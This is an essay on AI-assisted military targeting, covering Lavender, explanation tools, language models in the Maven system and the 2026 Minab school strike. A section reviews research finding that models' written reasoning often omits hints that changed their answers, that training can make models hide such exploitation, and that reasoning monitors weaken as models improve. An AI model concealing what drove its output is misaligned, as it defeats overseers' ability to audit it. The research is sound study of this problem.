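Seth Lazar, in *In Dubious Battle* (2018), argues against fixing one probability above which killing becomes permissible. He thinks decision-makers should weight how bad each possible outcome would be by its probability. As a simplified example, suppose that killing someone who isn't a militant is 12 times as bad as killing a junior militant is good. At odds of 9 to 1 that the target is a militant, the expected harm of a strike exceeds the expected benefit. At 17 to 1, after the independent check, the benefit is greater. The factor of 12 is invented, and people will disagree about the real one, but anyone who puts it between 9 and 17 should refuse to strike on the score alone and may strike after the check.

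The calculation also leaves out everyone else in the building. The army reportedly attacked men Lavender had marked while they were at home with their families. According to Time Out, soldiers in the film say the rules at first allowed them to kill 20 civilians for one Hamas suspect. The IDF says it assesses each strike separately and sets no such general limits. If the man isn't a militant, his family's deaths serve no military purpose. A 10 per cent chance of a mistake therefore reduces the expected military advantage by a tenth, while the harm to the family stays the same.

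The time of the attack also weakens the argument from urgency. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is about to attack. A junior militant asleep at home poses no such immediate threat, although he may fight the next day and be harder to find. Much of the hurry in Gaza came from the number of targets the army wanted to strike. If each name has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 names are all correct is about 1 in 38,000, so an army that works through the list knows that it will kill people who are not militants. Ben Daniel argues that lawyers miss this because each attack is judged separately under the law. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

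Every large military campaign kills some people by mistake, so foreseeing such deaths can't be enough to make a campaign wrong. The reported practice is open to criticism because the army had a way to find many of the mistakes in advance and decided that junior suspects were not worth the effort. Although some errors were unavoidable, a commander could not truthfully tell a wrongly marked man's family that the error that killed him was one of them.

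### The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment

Israeli law already covered the evidence needed to kill a suspected militant. In December 2006 the Supreme Court decided *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, usually called the Targeted Killings case. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, held that such killings were neither always lawful nor always unlawful, and set conditions the army had to meet each time.

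Barak treated members of militant groups as civilians who lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A committed member of a militant group who carries out one attack after another does not regain protection while he rests between them. Driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it counts as taking a direct part, but selling them food or medicine does not.

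Before an attack, the army must have well-founded information about the person's identity and activity. It bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify the information carefully if there is doubt. A score alone does not meet this condition, because it gives the likelihood that the person belongs to a group but no information about what he has done in it. If the army knows that one name in ten is wrong and has not looked into this one, it has the kind of doubt that calls for verification, although the court named no percentage and a government lawyer could argue that 90 per cent is well founded. Confirming that the target is a man does not resolve that doubt.

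The court also ruled out killing when a less harmful method, such as arrest, is available. It accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for soldiers, as it often would have been in Gaza in the autumn of 2023.

A government lawyer could also argue that these conditions don't apply to most of the people on Lavender's list. Barak's conditions concern civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The IDF told the Guardian that anyone it identifies as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target. On the IDF's view, an analyst has to establish that a man is a member but not what he has recently done. That is easier, but the army still has to distinguish members from police officers, cousins and men with the same nickname. Barak required good information to protect innocent people, who need that protection just as much when the army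 is deciding who belongs to the group.

After an attack on a suspected militant, the court required a thorough and independent investigation into whether the army had identified the right person and how it carried out the attack. In some cases the state should compensate an innocent person who was harmed. If an analyst had left a note about an intercepted call, investigators could listen to the recording and test the analyst's conclusion. If they had just a score, they could confirm only that it was above that day's threshold and that the target was male. To find out whether he was a fighter, they would have to start the inquiry the analyst had skipped. By then, the bomb would have destroyed his home and perhaps killed the relatives who could have told them.

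## Explanation tools and language models that write reasons

An investigator who has only a score might hope to learn more from the model that produced it. Engineers have built tools that estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a score. Language models, which are programs that generate text, can write a paragraph supporting a recommendation. Either could fill an empty target folder in seconds without providing any reason to kill the target.

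### Sharing out the credit for a score

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its features, the pieces of information the model used. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) names SHAP and LIME as the two most popular tools. SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) explains that SHAP treats the output as the sum of a starting value and one credit for each feature.

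Suppose a system scores a man at 80 out of 100. Its data show that he shares a phone with a known militant and belongs to a chat group that includes one. Lavender reportedly used this kind of information. Engineers run the model with and without each fact.

| Information the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10 |
| Shared phone only | 30 |
| Chat group only | 25 |
| Both | 80 |

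The phone's contribution depends on which fact the engineers add first. If they start with the phone, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the chat group then adds 50. If they start with the chat group, it adds 15, and the phone then adds 55. Shapley's method takes the average over both orders:

Phone: (20 + 55) ÷ 2 = 37.5

Chat group: (50 + 15) ÷ 2 = 32.5

The starting value of 10 and the credits add up to 80. Real models have many more features. Skynet used 80 features, which can be present or absent in about a million billion billion combinations, so tools estimate the credits from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

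A commander who sees these credits at least knows which evidence to check. An analyst can find out who was using the phone last week and whether the chat group belongs to a militia unit or a family.

But the credits are easy to misread. The phone alone adds 20 points and the chat group alone adds 15. The other 35 points appear only when the model has both facts, and Shapley's method splits them equally. Suppose the analyst discovers that the phone record is wrong and the man never shared a phone. Subtracting the phone's 37.5 points from 80 leaves 42.5, but the model gives a man with only the chat group 25. If the threshold for attack is 40, an analyst who relies on the subtraction would keep him on the list, even though rerunning the model would remove him.

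The credits also depend on whom the engineers compare him with. The starting value of 10 is the score for someone about whom the model has neither fact. If the engineers compare him with other members of his chat group instead, they start from 25, and the phone gets all of the remaining 55 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why he scores higher than someone about whom the model has neither fact, while the second explains why he scores higher than others in his group.

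Even a perfect attribution wouldn't show whether sharing a phone makes someone liable to attack. Brothers share phones, and so do people who can't afford one each. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, points out that the features a targeting system treats as relevant may have no bearing on a person's legal status. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* notes that SHAP and LIME can't establish causes in the world. Sharing a phone would get the same credit of 37.5 whether the man shares it because he fights alongside its owner or because he is married to the owner's sister.

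### When the tools disagree

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a different method, so the two tools often give engineers conflicting explanations of the same score.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used explanation tools. Of these, 21 had often run into explanations that disagreed. One described two explanations of the same refused loan, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against refusal in the other. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and again found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the participants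 either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that in Krishna and colleagues' results, the median rank correlation between methods that many people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Better engineering may not remove this disagreement, because Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable requirements at once. One of these is that the credits add up to the full change in the score, as they did in the example.

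The same review also defends the tools. Many of the methods compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. Engineers should treat a disagreement as a warning only after checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same comparison. This defense is fair, but it leaves more for whoever reads the target folder to check. The note "main factor: shared phone" is incomplete without the method and the comparison, and few commanders would know to ask for them.

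### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that engineers should build readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced everything the original model computes, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and its reader doesn't know which cases those are.

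An explanation can match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple imitation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An imitation of a targeting model could go wrong in the same way if it predicted the scores well from the district where people live, when the model had used their contacts.

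COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. A judge who sees only the score cannot notice these mistakes. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately. Anyone can read those rules and check the entries. A judge can also see that the rules ignore how serious the present crime is, and allow for that.

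Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires opacity. In Rudin's view, nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Rudin and colleagues expect in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that such a rule would keep opaque models out of nearly all high-stakes decisions.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest when the data are meaningful quantities, such as the number of phone towers a person passes in a day. Skynet used data like this, so the NSA could have been asked to show that a short list of rules would have done worse. The case is weaker for drone video, where Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains. Rudin also accepts using opaque models to aid discovery, which resembles using a score only as a lead.

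A readable model would still not give the commander a justifying reason. Suppose an army replaced its neural network with a single rule that marks anyone who shares a phone with a militant and belongs to a militant's chat group. The explanation of each recommendation would be short and completely faithful to how the system made it, but the family of a man killed on that recommendation could reply that he had done nothing except have a militant for a brother-in-law. A readable rule is useful earlier, because a military lawyer can read it before the army uses it and object that it does not describe fighting. With a neural network, the lawyer would have nothing so definite to object to.

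### Language models inside US targeting software

Language models seem to offer what attribution lacks, because their output can be worded as reasons. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, the US military has added Grok, a language model from the company xAI, to the Maven Smart System. They also cite reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude during operations in Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president. In an early phase of recent operations, US forces reportedly attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, about 2,000 of them generated by Grok.

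The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role for Claude, which "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both reports could be accurate, since they concern different models. "Generated" could mean that Grok proposed places no analyst had considered, or that it sorted and described places already in a database. The public reports do not show whether either model wrote the justifications that commanders read.

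If a model did write them, officers would have had a lot to read, since 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes for each target.

They also warn that natural language hides the underlying computation. In the invented case, a language model asked to justify the van driver's score of 0.91 might write: "The subject is a logistics courier. He visited a militia depot eleven times in three weeks, and his movements are consistent with resupply." An analyst can count the eleven visits in the phone records. But "militia depot" repeats the eight-year-old database entry, "logistics courier" repeats the score, and "consistent with resupply" could equally describe furniture deliveries. The paragraph seems to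 offer three pieces of evidence, but its only new fact is the eleven visits, which are innocent if the warehouse is a furniture store.

Villar distinguishes software that gathers and displays information from software that turns it into a finished target profile. The first leaves an officer free to judge what the information means, but a finished profile already contains much of that judgment. A language model can do either, depending on the request. "List every recorded visit to this building, with the source of each record" gives an analyst records to assess, while "explain why this man is a target" assumes that he is one.

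### Do the written reasons report what produced the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could be the missing explanation if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers test faithfulness by introducing a cause whose effect on the answer they can see.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models wrote reasons for the answer without mentioning the hint, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position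 of the stockings.

Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was a statement that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and model size made little difference.

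These percentages are inexact. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Grading the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Exam questions are also very different from target folders. Still, the differences between hints should worry an army. The models' reasoning disclosed the use of a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but disclosed reliance on a model's own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent. Targeting databases are full of earlier answers, such as an analyst's approval of a site years ago. If a model is given that approval, its reasoning may describe the satellite pictures and omit the approval, even though the approval decided its answer.

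Young found words that referred to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A commander would normally see the final answer, so an army that wants to investigate its strikes should keep the full reasoning as well.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to questions that contradict each other and argued for it differently each time. An analyst could test for this by asking in separate sessions whether the warehouse is a depot and whether it is a shop. If the model argues persuasively for both, its arguments are weak evidence for either.

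Training can also lead a model to write reasons that leave out what affected its output. Young cites another result from Chen and colleagues, who found that when training that rewarded outcomes led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. An army could cause a similar problem by accident. If its lawyers reject every rationale that mentions a man's relatives, and engineers train the model on those rejections, the rationales may stop mentioning relatives even though they still affect who is on the list.

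As models improve, their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to how they reached an answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that contribute to this. Models get better at solving problems without writing anything down as they get better at predicting text, and further training can increase their control over what their written reasoning looks like. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

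A model's written reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. A sentence such as "the site was approved before, so I will keep the label" would give an investigator an excellent lead, but its absence would prove very little.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

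A faithful explanation still has to help someone notice a mistake, and experiments on this are discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The readable models Rudin recommends therefore don't guarantee better checking.

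In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system as they judged reviews and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A commander needs the opposite, because an explanation is most valuable when it exposes a bad recommendation.

Explanations helped in a third experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes and an AI system that sometimes chose the wrong exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and check when an explanation makes it easy. For example, someone shown a route through a maze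 can follow it and look for walls.

These were all civilian tasks, and soldiers may behave differently. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted their algorithm, so an explanation might have raised their trust to a sensible level or to an excessive one. But the maze experiment suggests looking in a target folder for reasons that an officer can check. An officer can check "He unloaded rockets on the ridge at six on Tuesday evening" against footage of the ridge, if there is any, while "The shared phone contributed 37.5 points" offers nothing comparable to check.

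### Reasons that someone can check

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argue that a person who disagrees with a system's recommendation, and must decide whether to follow it, can't properly be responsible for the decision without an explanation of the recommendation. They argue that an explanation in terms of reasons is often the most suitable. Suppose an analyst thinks the van driver sells furniture, but the system marks him as a courier. The system may have information that the analyst lacks, or it may have missed the shop. The analyst can tell which only if the system gives a reason to weigh against the delivery sheets.

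*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2020) starts from the people a decision affects. It treats responsibility as a relation between someone who acts and someone else who may ask them why. On this view, explainable systems matter because they help the human who acts to answer. A chart of feature credits may satisfy an engineer, but it would be a poor answer to the driver's widow.

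Both arguments seem to require faithful explanations, which language models do not reliably give. But for justification, a true reason can be enough even if it isn't what led to the model's recommendation, as when drone footage confirms the model's statement that the driver unloaded rockets on Tuesday.

A model told to support a recommendation may search until it finds something suspicious. Suppose it could mention 20 suspicious facts, such as a late-night journey or a call to a militant's cousin, and each is true of 5 per cent of innocent people. If the facts are independent, at least one is true of 64 per cent of innocent people, so the model could write an accurate sentence against most of them. An army can limit this by also asking for evidence that the person is innocent, and by recording how many facts the model searched.

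The useful test for a stated reason is whether someone can check it against the facts without using the model. A reason that passes is not necessarily a good one, because a true statement may not show that a person is liable. The driver's folder might contain any of the following.

| Statement in the folder | Check that does not use the model | Would it make him liable if true? |
|---|---|---|
| His score is 0.91 | None | No |
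| His short stops contributed most to the score | None, although the phone records can confirm the stops | No |
| He visits a militia depot | Look inside the warehouse | Not by itself |
| He unloaded rockets at a firing position on Tuesday | Watch the footage and compare Tuesday's delivery sheet | Yes, if he is still taking part |

The check has to use evidence that the model did not write. A second language model that reads the same folder will probably repeat the word "depot", and so will an officer who reads the first model's summary. A true statement about the driver also doesn't settle whether the strike is proportionate. Wood (2026) observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system can find enemy vehicles reliably and never take the civilians beside them into account.

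Sometimes there is no time to check the model's explanation, which leaves the commander with a fluent claim and no more evidence than before. An analyst with six minutes would do better to spend them on the loading bay camera than on asking the model to elaborate.

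## The Minab school strike of 2026: what investigators and families could learn

The invented warehouse, which an old database entry still called a depot, has a real counterpart in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Anonymous American officials have told reporters that US military records still described the building as part of a naval base years after it became a school. Investigators reportedly found this within days, but nine months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

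### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. that Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and rang their parents, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools were closing. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a resident of Minab describes a father who collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven. They told him their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving, the man heard the explosions.

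Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, gathered accounts from survivors. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11.16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

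Iranian state media reported 168 dead. On 9 April the county prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Wrong labels can persist in news reports as well as in databases. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) still called the school all-girls in late November, although the prosecutor had counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

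Some of the pupils were children of officers in the Revolutionary Guard, which ran the base next door. Others came from local families, mostly from the Baluch minority. On Nagel's view, a father's rank could not justify attacking his child, so any justification for the strike had to concern the building.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a fence went up between it and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to The New York Times. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

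In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. This had no effect because the analyst used an intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

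Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the building "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If the reviewers relied on the same record each time, their reviews confirmed no more than Klein's repeated questions to his informant did.

When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created coordinates from the old data. Those officers are supposed to check the agency's data, and intelligence officers are supposed to compare older data with recent images. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March did not know why nobody had caught the mistake.

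Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites anonymous sources who said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

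How serious this was depends on what the alerts contained. If thousands of records carried a notice to verify them again before use, a commander would know that some were probably wrong, but not which ones. A notice that an analyst had seen a playground at this address would have been much harder to dismiss. The published accounts describe only warnings about old data, and the analyst's observation seems to have stayed in the unconnected tool.

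Few people remained whose main job was to prevent such mistakes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. By this account, Hegseth's department had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Ten people working ten-hour days for a week would have had 42 minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, while one person would have had about four.

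Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which identify protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

### What Maven does, and its part in the strike

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, lets officers compare weapons and order a strike on one screen. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, it can also suggest targets and help to rank them, and language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for it. None of these functions corrects a false entry in the data. If a school were listed as a "naval facility", Maven could match a suitable missile to its coordinates without any fault in the software.

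Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The base at Minab was a deliberate target, which planners select in advance, and it probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-recognition software to compare older and newer pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

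Most of the people who have described AI's part in the mistake are anonymous.

| Account | Who is speaking | What they say about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | Unnamed officials | New technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the error was probably human |
| Albergotti, 18 March | Unnamed former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | People missed changes that AI would probably have caught |
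| Erfan, 20 September, on Bloomberg's investigation | Unnamed officials involved in the review | Overreliance on AI contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts |
| Palantir, in the same article | The company, on the record | There is no evidence that its software was at fault, and it is not responsible for the data |
| The Pentagon, in the same article | A spokesperson, officially | No comment during the investigation |

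The Semafor and Bloomberg accounts can both be true. Semafor's sources deny that AI made the mistake, while Bloomberg's say that people relied too much on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that in February Maven lacked such a function or had a weaker one.

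If so, staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform. Palantir could have told them what the program checked, so they didn't need to understand a neural network to avoid this. This account is harder to reconcile with The New Arab's statement that the targeting platform did contain alerts about old data. Those alerts may have been in a different program, or may have covered the age of a record but not contradictions between sources.

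The Decoder also reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the more limited role that The New York Times described. The building had already been on a target list for years, so finding it did not require a language model. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that the military was using a "variety of advanced AI tools", but he was speaking about the whole war.

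### Why an explainable model would have repeated the mistake

Suppose Maven had recommended the building and given its reasons: "Listed as a naval facility, beside an active Guard base, and naval targets have priority." That explanation could have matched Maven's calculation exactly, and the target would still have been a school. The readable models that Rudin recommends would have made the same mistake, since a clear account of a calculation doesn't show that one of its inputs is false.

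An explanation would have helped more if it had given the source and age of each entry. The images used for the target were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. But age was probably not the only problem, because Erfan says a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If the military's image was from 2019, a careful look at it might have been enough to identify the school.

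AI could have helped by searching for evidence that the site was not a valid target. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps. Such software would raise false alarms, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school. But if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, five analysts spending an hour on each could check the 50 extra sites in a ten-hour day.

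As with a score used only as a lead, it would matter little if nobody could explain why the software flagged a site, because an analyst would then look at the pictures. A false alarm would waste an hour of work.

The main failure at Minab was that someone in the government had found a reason against the strike, but the people who approved it did not have that information. The analyst could truthfully say, "I reported the change," and an officer at Central Command could truthfully say, "The intelligence agency's data listed a naval building," but neither statement justifies the strike. If the requirement to give reasons covered only what each officer personally knew, an armed force could satisfy it by storing doubts about targets in a separate program from the targets themselves.

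No officer can read all of the millions of notes that a large intelligence agency holds, many of them wrong, but commanders don't need to if the agency has a reliable way for an analyst's doubt to reach the target list. In his first two questions to Hegseth, Kaine asks what formal procedures exist for reporting a concern about a target and for reviewing the target afterwards. On Scanlon's view, the families could reasonably reject a principle that let the military attack without such a procedure, because connecting two databases is a small burden compared with the risk to their children.

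Lack of time is also a weaker excuse here than it was at Kunduz. Klein had a few hours to decide about two tankers that might move. The military had years to examine the school, a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

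Nobody can know the system's true error rate unless the military examines what it hit and counts its mistakes. Someone might defend the system by its average, because the error rate was extremely low if the school was the only mistake among more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House claimed all of these targets were legitimate, four weeks after The New York Times had reported the preliminary finding about the school. But news organisations also documented damage to other civilian facilities. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

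### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and considered it clearly identifiable as a civilian building.

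The mission classified the attack as indiscriminate, a category that in humanitarian law includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Its legal ground was therefore recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

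This threshold is lower than the one the German prosecutor applied to Klein, which required him to have expected excessive civilian harm with certainty. Officers who sincerely believed they were attacking a naval building would not meet the German test, however careless they had been, but they might still have been reckless, depending on what they knew about the risk.

The bypassed warnings are therefore crucial evidence. A defence lawyer could argue that a general warning about old data does not make anyone aware of a danger to a particular school, and that an attack aimed at one building is not indiscriminate, even if the attackers were mistaken about the building's use. A prosecutor could answer that officers who approve 1,000 strikes from records they know to be old must realise that civilians may have moved into some of the buildings. To settle this, a court would need the wording of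 the alerts and the names of those who dismissed them. A criminal conviction would also require stronger proof than the mission's standard of reasonable grounds to believe.

The mission also reported that the United States had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not appear in the accounts from March, and it is a different reason from the label in the database. The two claims need different checks, because a naval building may keep its function for decades but a commander can leave within minutes. The families do not know whether the attackers chose the building because of its supposed function, because they expected to find the commander there, or both.

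### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. In the third stage, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency normally review all the relevant images and intelligence, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked the agency to do this.

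The sources connected the omission to an assessment from the previous year. The agency had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim, and its director later lost his job. A US official instead told Cohen that the Pentagon wanted an independent inquiry to replace the third stage, because agencies that might share the blame should not investigate themselves. That is a sensible reason to keep out the agency, which had supplied the false label. But Central Command, which also took part in the strike, has controlled the independent investigator's report since April. The official said the command needed to look further into failures that went back years.

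In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June senators drafted a bill to restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for answers.

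In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until at least 3 November, the date of the midterm elections. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Trump's statements have made it harder for families to get an official answer. In March he said without evidence that the strike was "done by Iran". ProPublica notes that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting beside the school, and that the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. But investigators had a database entry,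 a dated note and officers they could interview, whereas there might be no way to explain a neural network's score.

Some details may need to stay secret, such as how American satellites watch Iran. But the government's argument against Kareem, that a person who learns he is a target could escape, does not apply to a school it has already destroyed. About two dozen senators have asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong. Secrecy may also endanger other civilians. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews.

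### How the United States explained the Belgrade embassy bombing

The United States has explained a very similar mistake before. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. American databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the building with colleagues before the attack, but the strike went ahead. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that work on databases had suffered because the agency's staff were overstretched.

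Within six weeks, President Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, to Beijing. Pickering told Chinese officials how the CIA had located the wrong building and why neither the databases nor the later reviews had caught the mistake. The United States then agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

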